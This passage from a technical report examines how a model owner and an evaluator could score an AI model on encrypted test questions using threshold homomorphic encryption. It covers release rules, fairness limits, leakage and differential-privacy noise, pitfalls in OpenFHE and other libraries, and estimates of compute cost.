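But the register can't correct a badly written rule. OpenZeppelin's *Introduction*, a guide from a company that audits blockchain software, describes a program that calculates a 0.1% fee on an encrypted payment and gives the caller access to the result. If the program doesn't check whether the caller may use the payment, an attacker can submit somebody else's, decrypt the fee and multiply it by 1,000 to learn the amount. A grading service that accepted any ciphertext would have the same weakness. OpenZeppelin recommends granting as little access as possible, checking it at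 the point of use, making each approval valid only once, and waiting before an irreversible disclosure.

### A release rule for an evaluation

An owner and an evaluator can do this without a blockchain. They can sign a written rule before the test, and each can program its own machine to refuse any decryption that breaks the rule. The rule might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
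| Inputs | hashes of the encrypted weights, questions and answers |
| Computation | hash of the program, library version and scheme parameters |
| Output | one whole number from 0 to 1,000, extracted into its own ciphertext |
| Check | both parties repeat the run and compare hashes |
| Waiting period | 24 hours for objections after the hashes match |
| Delivery | both partial decryptions go to a named neutral body |
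| Deadline | a party that sends nothing within a day has defaulted |
| Limit | three releases for this set of questions, each with its own number |
| Noise | width of the flooding noise, and any noise in the score itself |
| End | both parties delete their key shares after the last release |

In layout B, the first entry would omit the weights, and the check would consist of control tests or a proof. The last entry protects whatever remains encrypted. With a 2-out-of-2 key, if one party actually deletes its share and no backup survives, the old ciphertexts can never be read again.

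### Whoever combines first

Suppose both parties agree that (211, 322) is the right result ciphertext. The owner's partial decryption is 28 and the evaluator's is 611, and together they give a score of 11.

If the evaluator sends 611 first, the owner can read the score. If the owner needed 12 to pass and the score falls short, it can claim that its server has crashed and never send 28. The evaluator then has no score to publish and can't prove that the owner saw one.

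If the owner sends 28 first, the evaluator can read the score and keep it secret, or falsely announce a 9. The owner can't disprove the 9 without the evaluator's partial decryption. If the owner asks for it, the evaluator can add 2·64 to 611 and send 739, which is consistent with the false score.

Signed commitments make misreporting harder. Before either party reveals its partial decryption, both sign and exchange hashes of their partial decryptions, with zero-knowledge proofs that they computed them correctly. The evaluator can't switch to 739 later because the hash wouldn't match. As Chang and Li note, the final combination involves no secrets, so any outsider with both partial decryptions can repeat it. But a hash doesn't force anyone to reveal the partial decryption behind it, so whoever receives the other's first can still withhold their own.

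### Why more messages don't solve it

The parties might try to reveal the result in many small steps, so that neither is ever far ahead. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that this can't be perfectly fair. In Cleve's setting, two parties try to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages over r rounds, and either may quit early.

At every point, each party has a fallback bit that it would output if the other quit. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent. At the end, they agree with a probability of at least 1/2 + g, where g is 1/2 if honest parties always agree. Some message must therefore make them more likely to agree, and its sender can exploit this by working out its own fallback before sending the message. If that is the bit it wants, it sends the message and then quits; otherwise, it quits without sending the message.

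Call the fallbacks a_i for party A and b_i for party B. Cleve defines one such cheat for each party, round and preferred bit, plus one that quits at the very start, which makes 4r + 1. The two cheats playing A in round i together bias B's output by

Pr[a_i = b_i] − Pr[a_i = b_(i−1)],

and the two playing B bias A's output by

Pr[b_i = a_(i+1)] − Pr[b_i = a_i].

Over all rounds, the terms in the middle cancel. What remains is the probability that the final fallbacks agree minus the probability that the initial ones do. Adding the bias from the cheat that quits at the start brings the total to at least g, so at least one of the 4r + 1 cheats causes a bias of

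g/(4r + 1) or more.

With ten rounds and parties who always agree when neither cheats, the bound is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. A thousand rounds reduce it to about 0.01%, but no number of rounds brings it to zero. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the cheating party follows the protocol and only chooses when to stop. Cleve extends the result to larger groups in which half of the members cheat.

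Cleve's result applies to scores because a fair way to open any shared value would make every computation fair. The parties could first compute shares of the output, which reveal nothing separately, and then open them fairly. They could therefore toss a coin fairly, which Cleve ruled out.

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can still compute some useful functions with complete fairness. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) studied which functions with a yes-or-no result allow it. These exceptions don't provide a general method for opening a finished result ciphertext, so they offer little help here.

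### Partial remedies

A neutral receiver is probably the best option for two parties. Both encrypt their partial decryptions for the receiver, which combines them and publishes the score. It holds no key share, and with proper flooding it learns only the score, so it has much less power than a third share holder. The owner can still refuse to send its partial decryption, but it has to decide before it sees the score. This restriction doesn't help much if the owner's own tests already lead it to expect a failure. The receiver could also tip off one side or suppress the score. Bucknall and colleagues warn that owners may resist giving an intermediary control over an evaluation, though here the receiver controls only the delivery of the score.

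An honest majority, which a 2-out-of-3 rule can provide, also prevents withholding, but it requires giving a third party a share of the key.

Gradual release is an older idea. Cleve considers a small bias acceptable for exchanging secrets, an application that Luby, Micali and Rackoff had studied in 1983. In one simple version, each party encrypts its partial decryption under a fresh random key, proves that it did so correctly, and sends the ciphertext. They then take turns revealing one bit of their keys. If somebody stops, both can search for the remaining bits, and the honest party has at most one more bit to find. (Revealing the score itself bit by bit would be a mistake, because its first bit may already show whether the model passed.)

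This favours the party with more computing power, which is usually the model owner. Suppose the owner can try 10^12 keys per second and the evaluator 10^9. If the owner stops with 50 bits left to find, it needs at most 19 minutes to find them. The evaluator has 51 bits left and may need 26 days.

The parties can also make withholding unprofitable. In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, Groce and Katz study parties who act in their own interest rather than cheating regardless of the consequences. They observe that an earlier impossibility result concerned parties who had no reason to compute the function even if fairness was guaranteed. An owner that prefers no score to a bad one may also have no reason to take part. A contract that treats a missing partial decryption as a fail gives the owner a reason, but it must penalize only the party that defaulted. Otherwise, the evaluator could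 fail a model by withholding its own message. Signed and timestamped messages sent through the neutral receiver would show who was late.

### What an honest score gives away

A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so one score reveals at most log2(1,001) bits, or just under 10. Releasing a mark for every question would reveal up to 1,000 bits. Releasing ten subject scores, each covering 100 questions, would reveal up to about 67 bits.

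This matters most if the owner wants to learn the answers. It can submit three "models", one that always answers A, one that always answers B and one that always answers C. Individual marks from these submissions reveal every answer on a four-option test, while total scores reveal only how many questions have each answer.

The owner can also learn what the questions are about. It tests its normal model, then a copy that gives a wrong answer whenever a question mentions anthrax. The drop in the score is the number of questions mentioning anthrax that the normal model got right. This can happen even if the parties follow the release rule both times.

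An evaluator can work out individual marks by choosing overlapping sets of questions. The simplest way is to run a test twice, leaving out one question the second time. Better choices need fewer tests. For questions a, b, c and d, three scores are enough:

- a + b + c
- a + b + d
- a + c + d.

Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 2. The first two differ by 1, so c was right and d was wrong. The third score then gives a = 1, and the first gives b = 0. If the first two scores are equal, c and d have the same mark. The third score is then a + 2c, which determines a and c, and the first score gives b. Counting bits shows that an evaluator needs at least 101 scores to recover 1,000 arbitrary marks.

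By the same count, stealing a whole model through its scores is impractical. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each contain up to 112 billion bits, which would take more than 11 billion scores. Smaller secrets are easier to extract. For example, whether a model refuses a particular request is a single bit, and a well-chosen test can reveal it. Releasing more detailed outputs also increases the risk. Bucknall and colleagues cite an attack that works out part of a model's architecture from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

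### Budgets and coarse results

A release budget should count all scores that depend on the same questions or the same model, even if the parties change keys in between. New keys restart the budget for flooding noise, but anyone who received earlier scores still has them. The rule should also fix the question set by its hash and ban overlapping subsets. Otherwise, the evaluator could use the three-score trick within a generous budget.

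Coarse results make the budget last longer. A result with five grades reveals at most 2.3 bits, and a pass or fail result reveals at most one. However, an owner can build a model that scores at the pass mark, then change its behaviour on one kind of question and see whether it still passes. Coarse results slow this probing but don't prevent it, so a limit on attempts is also necessary.

### Adding noise to the score

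The parties can also add random noise to the score while it is encrypted. Unlike flooding noise, this noise consists of whole points and stays in the published result.

The usual way to choose it is differential privacy. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, give the general definition. In its simplest form, changing one item in the data may multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Here an item is one question, which changes the true score by at most one point. Noise k with probability

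P(k) = (1 − α)/(1 + α) · α^|k|, where α = e^(−ε),

satisfies the definition, because shifting k by one changes its probability by a factor of at most 1/α = e^ε. Its standard deviation is √(2α)/(1 − α). In a test with 1,000 questions, the loss of accuracy is as follows.

| ε per release | Standard deviation, in points | In percentage points | Total ε after 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 20 |
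| 0.1 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 28.3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 141 | 14 | 0.2 |

The last column follows from the rule that ε adds up over releases. At ε = 0.1, the noise is about as large as the sampling error, which is 14.5 points for a model that gets 70% of questions right. Noise of that size seems acceptable in a reported percentage, but it can change a pass/fail verdict. With a pass mark of 701, a model with a true score of 710 would fail 19% of the time.

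Encryption helps because the parties need to add noise only once, to the total. If they released individual marks and randomly flipped some of them to get the same ε of 0.1, the total calculated from those marks would have a standard deviation of about 316 points. Yıldırım and colleagues found a similar advantage in federated learning. Their best method trained under encryption and added noise only to the final model. Its test loss was 1.09, compared with 2.37 when noise was added to the updates throughout training, and its ε was also lower, at 4.32 compared with 7.26. They estimated ε from simulated attacks, so a better attack could show that less privacy remains. They studied training, so the loss figures don't apply to test scores.

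Neither party should draw the noise alone, because an owner who knows the noise can subtract it, and an evaluator could add 50 points and claim it was random noise. Instead, each party can encrypt random bits, which the server adds modulo 2 and converts into noise with a lookup table. If either party chooses its bits honestly, the noise is random and nobody knows it. Both parties can still repeat the computation in layout A, because the encrypted bits are among the recorded inputs.

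A repeated request for the same score must return the earlier result, because with fresh noise each time, an owner could average 100 results and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.4. Noise of this size also protects single questions much better than whole topics. If the normal model got 100 anthrax questions right, the copy that fails them would score about 100 points lower, and noise of 14 points wouldn't hide the drop.

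## How mature are OpenFHE and the other libraries?

Free software already lets an owner and an evaluator make a joint key, compute with it and decrypt a score together. But the libraries that work with only two parties assume that both follow the protocol, and their default settings often add too little noise. The parties would have to choose safer settings and write the commitments, proofs and checks themselves.

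OpenFHE, a C++ library that also has Python and R versions, offers the widest range of schemes. It includes all the main ones but supports threshold decryption only for BFV, BGV and CKKS. It has no multi-key encryption, as a reply in the forum thread *Implementations of multi-key FHE schemes* confirms, so an evaluator that wants to encrypt its questions once for several owners would have to implement multi-key encryption itself.

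### From key generation to fusion

OpenFHE's threshold code follows the protocols of Asharov and colleagues and of Mouchet and colleagues, according to the thread *What is the threshold multi-party secret sharing case*. Most of the threshold functions appear in OpenFHE's *Program Listing for File base-multiparty.h*.

1. The owner calls KeyGen, which makes its key share and an ordinary public key.
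2. The evaluator passes that public key to MultipartyKeyGen, which draws the evaluator's share and returns the joint public key.
3. Both make the relinearisation key with MultiMultEvalKey and related functions, and the rotation keys with MultiEvalAtIndexKeyGen or MultiEvalSumKeyGen.
4. After the computation, the owner calls MultipartyDecryptLead and the evaluator calls MultipartyDecryptMain.
5. Either party passes both outputs to MultipartyDecryptFusion, which adds them up and rounds.

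In OpenFHE's *Program Listing for File rns-multiparty.cpp*, the lead party's decryption call computes c0 + c1·s1 plus noise, and the other party's call computes c1·s2 plus noise. In the key generation example, the ciphertext (941, 396) held a score of 11 and both key shares were 1. Without noise, the lead party's output is 313 modulo 1024 and the other party's is 396, which add up to 709, or 11·64 + 5. If both parties call the lead function by mistake, they get 626, which rounds to a score of 10. This looks like a genuine score, so the parties should agree in advance who leads.

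Step 2 makes it even easier for the last party to cheat. In the earlier attack, the evaluator had to publish 791 so that the sum would equal its own key, 398. With OpenFHE it can return 398 as the joint key, and the owner can't tell the difference. In step 1, the owner draws the public random polynomial a, although neither party should choose it alone. A safer program would derive this polynomial from an agreed string, have each party commit to its own public key, and only then combine the keys with MultiAddPubKeys.

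MultipartyKeyGen also has a version that takes a list of private keys. Whoever runs it holds every share, so it is unsuitable for a real evaluation.

None of this contradicts OpenFHE's security claims, because its *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* assume an attacker who performs only valid operations and never tampers with a ciphertext.

### Fixed noise is the default

For BFV and BGV, the parties can choose between two settings, FIXED_NOISE_MULTIPARTY and NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY. Fixed noise is the default for BFV, according to OpenFHE's *Variable lbcrypto::BFVRNS_SCHEME_DEFAULTS::multipartyMode*. With this setting, each party adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^20, or about a million, whatever the computation.

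In the forum thread *Security Guarantees and Best Practices for FIXED_NOISE_MULTIPARTY vs. NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY*, one respondent wrote that fixed noise gives some security for a few hundred decryptions but "is not generally secure", and recommended noise flooding for provable security or for a large number of decryptions.

The forum's figure of a few hundred decryptions is a poor guide for a model test, even one that releases a single score, because the noise that must be hidden depends on the computation. In layout B, the owner multiplies ciphertexts by known weights, which multiplies their noise too. If a ciphertext has noise of 300 and the weight is 30,000, the product has noise of 9 million. That is more than eight times 2^20, the standard deviation of the noise meant to hide it.

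The flooding setting adds far more noise. OpenFHE stores the modulus q as a product of primes that each fit into a machine word, and flooding adds two more primes, as OpenFHE's *Program Listing for File constants-defs.h* shows. Each party draws its noise uniformly from a range as large as the product of all the primes except the first. Leaving out the first prime keeps enough room for the message.

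If every prime is about 60 bits long, the modulus grows by 120 bits, and the range of the noise is about 2^60 times the modulus that the computation would otherwise need. The ciphertext noise must be smaller than that original modulus for decryption to work, so by the smudging bound the statistical distance in BFV is below 2^−60 per coefficient, which is good protection. The 120 extra bits are more than the 70 to 78 that Checri and colleagues measured for proper smudging, so the slowdown is probably at least as large.

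Some other settings are easy to get wrong.

- The default number of parties is 1, according to OpenFHE's *Variable lbcrypto::BFVRNS_SCHEME_DEFAULTS::thresholdNumOfParties*. The library uses this number to estimate how large the joint secret can be, so an owner and an evaluator must set it to 2.
- With a t-out-of-n rule, the number to enter is n. A user in the thread *OpenFHE-Python* had misunderstood this and got meaningless numbers from a decryption.
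- For BFV and BGV, OpenFHE uses the expected numbers of additions and key switches to set the noise. Both default to 0 in the R version. A test that adds up 1,000 marks should declare them, since attacks on noise estimates exploit additions that the library did not expect.

The R manual, *R Interface to the OpenFHE Fully Homomorphic Encryption Library* (Narasimhan, 2026), gives questionable advice about noise. It recommends leaving the noise setting at its default, which is fixed noise, unless the user is deliberately trading leakage against performance.

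### CKKS needs a trial run

In CKKS, the parties can't set the multiparty noise mode or the number of parties. Threshold decryption uses the fixed noise of 2^20 unless they follow a separate procedure. A reply in the thread *Support for NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY in threshold CKKS* describes that procedure.

1. Run the computation in the mode EXEC_NOISE_ESTIMATION and measure the error in the result.
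2. Multiply that error by the number of parties, to cover the worst case.
3. Enter the estimate, switch to EXEC_EVALUATION and NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT, and run the computation again with 128-bit words.

An ordinary 64-bit word is too short to hold both the message and the flooding noise. Since version 1.5.0, OpenFHE has also offered composite scaling, a faster alternative that spreads each large number over several ordinary words.

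The two runs double the computation. In layout A, neither party can do the first run on the real data alone, since each has only half of it. They can use stand-in data, but it should produce at least as much noise as the real weights and questions. A reply in another thread, *Using NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT for CKKS in a multiparty setting*, suggests worst-case bounds for the encrypted data.

The user in that thread was trying to add three numbers whose sum is 5,768.02. With three parties the program returned −536.84, and with seven it stopped because the noise was too large. Composite scaling removed the error message but gave a sum of 202.37. The library estimated the precision of this wrong answer at 31 bits, so a high precision estimate doesn't show that a score is right. The sum had overflowed because the user had set the multiplicative depth to 0, which left too little room for numbers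 of this size. Setting the depth to 1 fixed it.

The program contained another mistake, which nobody in the thread pointed out. OpenFHE gives the noise estimate as a base-2 logarithm, and the user multiplied this logarithm by the number of parties. The error message shows an estimate of 60.57 bits for seven parties, so the original estimate was 60.57/7 = 8.65 bits. Seven times as much noise is 8.65 + log2(7) = 11.46 bits, so the program overestimated the noise by a factor of about 2^49.

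The same message puts the flooding factor at 16.79 bits. This matches the formula

√(12τ)·2^(s/2)

for s = 30 bits of statistical security and τ = 1 shared decryption. The user had set neither value, so these appear to be the defaults. They are too low for commercial weights under a key that the parties reuse. With s = 40 and τ = 1,000, the factor is 26.8 bits, so the parties need ten more bits of room.

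Parties who skip this procedure get weaker assurances. According to OpenFHE's security notes, the default configuration can tolerate at least 128 related CKKS decryptions, and at least 10,000 in practice, but this isn't provable IND-CPA-D security. A compile-time factor M raises the minimum from 128 to 128·(M + 1)/2. Setting M = 15 allows 1,024 decryptions and reduces precision by 1.5 bits.

### Refreshing a ciphertext together

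OpenFHE and Lattigo both let the parties refresh a ciphertext interactively instead of bootstrapping it. Alexandru and colleagues describe a general method for any number of parties and a more efficient one for two.

OpenFHE's two-party method starts from shares of the noisy value. Suppose that value is 20 and the parties hold 620 and 424 modulo q = 1024. These add up to 1044, so the parties can't just move them to a larger modulus, where the extra 1024 would no longer disappear. The shares are −404 and 424 when written in the range −512 to 512. Each party adds q/2 = 512 if its share is larger than q/4 = 256 in absolute value. Both shares are, so both parties add 512 and get 108 and −88 modulo 1024. The two additions cancel modulo 1024, and the new shares add up to exactly 20.

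One party now encrypts its share under the joint public key with a large modulus, and the other adds its own share to that ciphertext, which produces a refreshed encryption of 20. This fails if one share is just above the limit and the other just below it, so the value must be tiny compared with q.

The code adds no noise to the second party's share and no fresh randomness to the final ciphertext. If the first party receives that ciphertext, it can subtract the one it sent to expose the second party's share, which soon reveals the key. The second party should add a fresh encryption of zero before sending anything back.

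The general method hides the value with masks of at least 128 bits, according to a post in *Distributed / Multiparty Bootstrapping*. The masking typically uses three extra levels, so the server has to stop computing and request a refresh earlier.

### A total can reveal every mark

Even a program written in good faith can release more than the score. For example, OpenFHE's EvalSum function adds up the values in different positions of a ciphertext, but positions other than the one holding the total may still contain partial sums.

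Suppose a ciphertext has eight positions, with the marks 1, 0, 1 and 1 in the first four and zeros in the rest. The server rotates it by one place and adds, then rotates the result by two places and adds. The first four positions now contain 3, 2, 2 and 1. The first is the score, but anyone who decrypts all four can recover the first three marks by subtracting neighbours (3 − 2 = 1, 2 − 2 = 0 and 2 − 1 = 1) and read the last mark, 1, from the fourth position.

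OpenFHE leaves it to application developers to prevent this. The general solution is to multiply the result by a vector with a 1 in the score's position and 0 everywhere else, which uses one more level. In BFV, the server can instead add random numbers to the unwanted positions if no further computation follows. EvalInnerProduct has the same problem because it calls EvalSum.

### A third holder, and TFHE

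OpenFHE also offers t-out-of-n decryption for BFV, BGV and CKKS, but according to a reply on the project's forum, it was experimental and not available in the Python version.

OpenFHE's recovery method works differently from Lattigo's, so the attack on holders who change partners doesn't carry over directly. Each party uses ShareKeys to split its own key share among the others. If a party drops out, the others rebuild its share with RecoverSharedKey and decrypt on its behalf. The missing party's share then exists on someone else's machine. In a test with a neutral body, one network failure could leave the evaluator holding the owner's share permanently. The parties should make new keys after any recovery, and an owner with encrypted weights should probably not agree to this method.

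OpenFHE can compute with TFHE and FHEW under a single key, but the threshold version is an early prototype on a side branch. The developers reserved room for flooding noise but had not added the noise, and they were not actively working on it when a user asked.

### Lattigo and Zama

Lattigo is written in Go and provides much of the same functionality as OpenFHE. Zama wrote its threshold code in Rust and designed it for many operators rather than two rivals.

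| | OpenFHE | Lattigo | Zama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold schemes | BFV, BGV, CKKS | BFV, BGV, CKKS | TFHE, BFV, BGV |
| Key holders | n-out-of-n; t-out-of-n experimental | n-out-of-n and t-out-of-n | t-out-of-n, with at least four holders |
| Attackers tolerated | must follow the protocol | must follow the protocol | fewer than a third, or a quarter in some settings; may deviate |
| Key generation | adding up shares | adding up shares | full multiparty computation |
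| Noise at decryption | flooding, but fixed noise by default | flooding, at a width the user should check | flooding after a bootstrapping, or rounding by multiparty computation |
| Licence | BSD 2-clause | Apache 2.0 | BSD 3-clause Clear |
| Patents | Duality holds one on threshold key generation | the same patent may matter | several; full list to follow |
| Threshold code in production | none named by the team | none named by the team | Zama's blockchain |

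Lattigo and OpenFHE both leave it to users to choose enough noise. For two parties, the choice between the libraries depends mostly on the programming language and on OpenFHE's wider range of single-key schemes.

Zama's code is the most mature of the three. Ballandras and colleagues report that it runs in production, that the Zama ceremony tested its key generation there, and that external companies have audited it. But an owner and an evaluator can't use its threshold protocols by themselves. Zama also provides the public version, *threshold fhe*, as a snapshot to use at one's own risk and limits free use to research and prototyping, according to the readme.

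Repeating a TFHE computation to check it can produce a different ciphertext on a different type of processor. Ballandras and colleagues explain that TFHE uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors can differ between processors. In their experiments, x86 machines produced identical ciphertexts, but ARM machines produced different ones that decrypted to the same value. If the owner and the evaluator compare hashes, they need the same type of processor to avoid mistaking an honest computation for fraud.

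The libraries' licences don't remove all patent risk. Duality Technologies, which employs several OpenFHE developers, holds US patent 11,962,679 on threshold FHE key generation. OpenFHE's licence has no explicit patent grant, and Zama's expressly grants no patent rights. Lattigo's Apache licence grants patent rights, but only from its contributors. A company planning a commercial evaluation service should ask a patent lawyer before it picks a library.

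### The NIST call

NIST is collecting detailed designs for threshold cryptography and published the final call, IR 8214C, in January 2026. Teams first present a preview and can then submit a package with a specification, open-source code, measurements and notes on patents. NIST lists 60 previews from three rounds in 2026. Five of them propose threshold FHE, while most are for digital signatures and other tools.

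| Preview | Team members | Round | Patents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANTHERIA | 26 | first | yes |
| Zama | 13 | first | yes |
| Kryptallage | 16 | third | no |
| MOZI | 6 | third | no |
| Tulva | 6 | third | no |

On November 20, 2026, after the last preview talks, NIST's page still listed no confirmed deadline for the packages. Ballandras and colleagues expect the call to produce public reference material that gives users more confidence, but the call doesn't set a standard. They say that TFHE is being standardised at ISO, the international standards body, but that threshold FHE has no such process.

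PANTHERIA matters most to users of OpenFHE and Lattigo because its team maintains both libraries. The team promises threshold versions of BFV, BGV and FHEW with decryption that withstands cheating parties. The BFV version will include a variant that splits large numbers into digits, so the noise grows much more slowly with the size of the numbers. In the team's talk at NIST, Polyakov, Peikert and Liu (2026) reported that a prototype multiplies 64-bit numbers in roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with several seconds in TFHE.

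Two other promised protections, proofs for key generation and for the server's computation, are less certain. The team wants to add both, but in January it had not decided whether the package would include either. It estimated the overhead of proving the computation at roughly 10 to 100 times.

None of the three proposed systems includes CKKS, although the same talk calls it the main scheme for machine learning. An evaluation that runs a model in CKKS would therefore depend on today's passively secure protocols, unless the server converts the score into one of the exact schemes before decryption.

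Encrypted weights may also need to stay secret for many years, possibly into a time when large quantum computers exist. Polyakov, Peikert and Liu note that FHE relies on the same or related lattice problems as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist such computers. But FHE uses different parameters, which need their own security estimates.

### A checklist for OpenFHE

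A team that wants to run a two-party evaluation with OpenFHE today would have to do at least the following.

| | Task | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Configure | Noise in BFV and BGV | select NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY; set two parties and the expected additions and key switches |
| Configure | Noise in CKKS | estimate the worst case; add log2(2) = 1 bit for two parties if the trial used a single key; set the statistical security and the number of decryptions |
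| Configure | Room for results | leave enough space for the largest possible value |
| Configure | Security level | the default is 128 bits against ordinary computers; the library also has levels for quantum attackers |
| Add | Safe key generation | derive a from an agreed string; use commitments and proofs that the shares are small |
| Add | Honest decryption | prove each partial decryption and send it over an authenticated channel |
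| Add | Release control | compare hashes of the result ciphertext, count releases and refuse anything outside the agreed rule |
| Add | Clean output | clear every position except the score |
| Add | Safe refreshing | add a fresh encryption of zero after each two-party refresh |
| Audit | Noise | compare the flooding noise with the worst-case noise of the actual program |
| Audit | Correctness | run the whole process on a public model and questions with a known score |
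| Audit | Borrowed code | OpenFHE's networked examples are for teaching and may not show the best way to distribute keys |
| Audit | Legal position | check the licence and patents for the intended use |

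## What would it cost to evaluate a model this way?

For a model with 8 billion weights, a multiple-choice test of 1,000 encrypted questions would take about 30 GPU-hours, and renting the hardware would cost less than $100. That estimate is for layout B, where the owner's weights stay unencrypted on its own machines. Encrypting the weights too, as in layout A, might multiply the cost by three to ten. Both estimates are for a model that answers each question with a single letter.

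The cost has five parts: key setup, encryption and transfer, inference (running the model), scoring, and joint decryption. Two parties can set up their keys in minutes and reuse them, and decrypting one score takes about a second. Inference accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost.

The joint key adds little to this overhead. In his talk, Stehlé points out that computing under a joint key is exactly the same as computing under an ordinary one, and that this computation accounts for most of the overhead. The joint key adds to it in two ways. Flooding needs extra room, which slowed BFV multiplications by a factor of up to 4.3. In CKKS, the server can limit the extra precision to the last few steps. Adding up shares also produces a poorer key, though this matters little with two parties.

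### How fast encrypted language models run

Most recent measurements use Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights and an input of 128 encrypted tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for a short question with four options. They time one forward pass, in which the model reads the whole input and produces its first output.

Progress has been fast. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presented a system in December 2025. A month later, *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reported that this system needed 295 seconds on eight H100 graphics cards, while its own took 85 seconds on eight much cheaper RTX 4090 cards. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) released code in September 2026 that runs on a single H100. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented Park and colleagues'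 method with a compiler that plans how to divide the work among several cards.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Time for 128 encrypted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 295 s |
| Park and colleagues, paper | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s, with 3,968 unencrypted tokens before them |
| Park and colleagues, later talk | Llama, 7–8 billion weights | 8 RTX 5090 | 15 s |
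| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 25.3 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |

None of these runs encrypted the weights, so they are evidence for layout B only. They also used ordinary keys with a single holder.

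Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 20 systems and found that encrypted inference is still roughly 10,000 times slower than normal inference. They conclude that this rules out many applications where a person is waiting for an answer, but test scores aren't needed immediately. By their ratio, the 1,000 questions would take about nine seconds on one card without encryption and about a day with it.

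Accuracy may be a bigger worry for an evaluator. CKKS can only add and multiply, so these systems replace the model's other functions with polynomials that are accurate only within a certain range. Fan and colleagues chose their ranges using ordinary English text, and added safety margins and checks because they couldn't guarantee that every input would stay in range. Questions about toxins or computer exploits may well differ from that text, and under encryption nobody can see a wrong intermediate value. The parties should therefore set the ranges using public questions on the same subjects.

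Some systems also retrain the model or replace parts of it to make encryption easier, so the evaluator would be testing a different model from the one customers use. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

### A thousand questions in layout B

The estimate for layout B rests on these assumptions:

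- The model is the size of Llama-3-8B.
- Each question fits into 128 tokens, including its options.
- The model reads each question once, and its answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates highest.
- Each RTX PRO 6000 card handles one question at a time, in 85.3 seconds.
- Each question takes up 16 ciphertexts of about 20 megabytes, and the connection carries 1 gigabit per second.
- The joint key adds 20% to the computation.
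- A card costs $3 per hour to rent.

Inference then takes 1,000 × 85.3 seconds, or 23.7 GPU-hours. Eight cards working on separate questions finish in about three hours. Splitting each question across all eight would return individual answers sooner but lengthen the test to about six hours, because eight cards run a single question only about four times as fast as one card (You et al.).

The encrypted questions total 320 gigabytes and take about 43 minutes to send, which can happen during the computation. To make them smaller, the evaluator could also encrypt them with a much smaller modulus and let the server enlarge it by bootstrapping.

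Before encrypting a question, the evaluator must turn each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. In Fan and colleagues' system, the client looks these up in a table that is part of the model. They treat all the weights as public, but a commercial owner may not want to share the table, which contains about 525 million numbers, or 6.5% of the model. The evaluator could instead encrypt a vector for each token, with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere, and let the server do the lookup. That would take about 500 ciphertexts per question instead of 16. The estimate assumes that the owner shares the table.

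Scoring takes little extra work. *MOAI* (2026) reports that its encrypted search for the most likely next token covers all 128,256 entries in Llama-3's vocabulary in 2.5 seconds. At that speed, scoring 1,000 questions would take 42 minutes on one card. A multiple-choice test needs only the ratings of four letters per question, and all 4,000 ratings fit into one ciphertext, so the server can compare them at once and multiply the outcome by the encrypted answer key. The approximations can still change an answer when two options are nearly tied.

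The total is about 29 GPU-hours, or $88. With Fan and colleagues' open-source code on H100 cards, it would be about 123 GPU-hours, or $370.

### Iris matching, with both sides encrypted

The closest large threshold workload to layout A is the iris-matching system mentioned earlier, from *Private Iris Recognition with High-Performance FHE* (Ha, Hanrot and colleagues, 2026). In the demonstration Stehlé describes, eight RTX 5090 cards compared all 992 query vectors with all 115,000 entries in 1.8 seconds, and the key holders released only a yes or no.

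Each iris template has about 16,384 bits, so comparing every query with every entry takes roughly 1.9 trillion multiplications. A forward pass of an 8-billion-weight model on 128 tokens takes about one trillion, so the number of multiplications doesn't explain why iris matching is easier.

Comparing irises is easier than running a language model under encryption because the computation is shallow. The server multiplies two matrices and compares each result with a cutoff. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with several matrix products. It also has functions between those products that CKKS can only approximate, and the server has to bootstrap repeatedly to continue the computation. You et al. found that long chains of bootstrapping limit how much adding cards can help. Iris comparisons don't depend on one another, so the server can divide them among as many cards as it has. The iris inputs are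 also single bits, whereas a language model has to keep its intermediate values accurate through all its layers.

The demonstration does show that a server can multiply very large encrypted matrices quickly. The iris database contains about 1.9 billion encrypted values, nearly a quarter of the number of weights in an 8-billion-weight model.

### A thousand questions in layout A

Encrypted weights make every matrix product slower. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, so multiplying it by a plaintext takes two polynomial multiplications. Multiplying it by another ciphertext takes four, and the server must then relinearise the result. Park and colleagues say that the individual operations and the algorithms for encrypted matrices require much more computation, and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) also reports substantially higher overhead.

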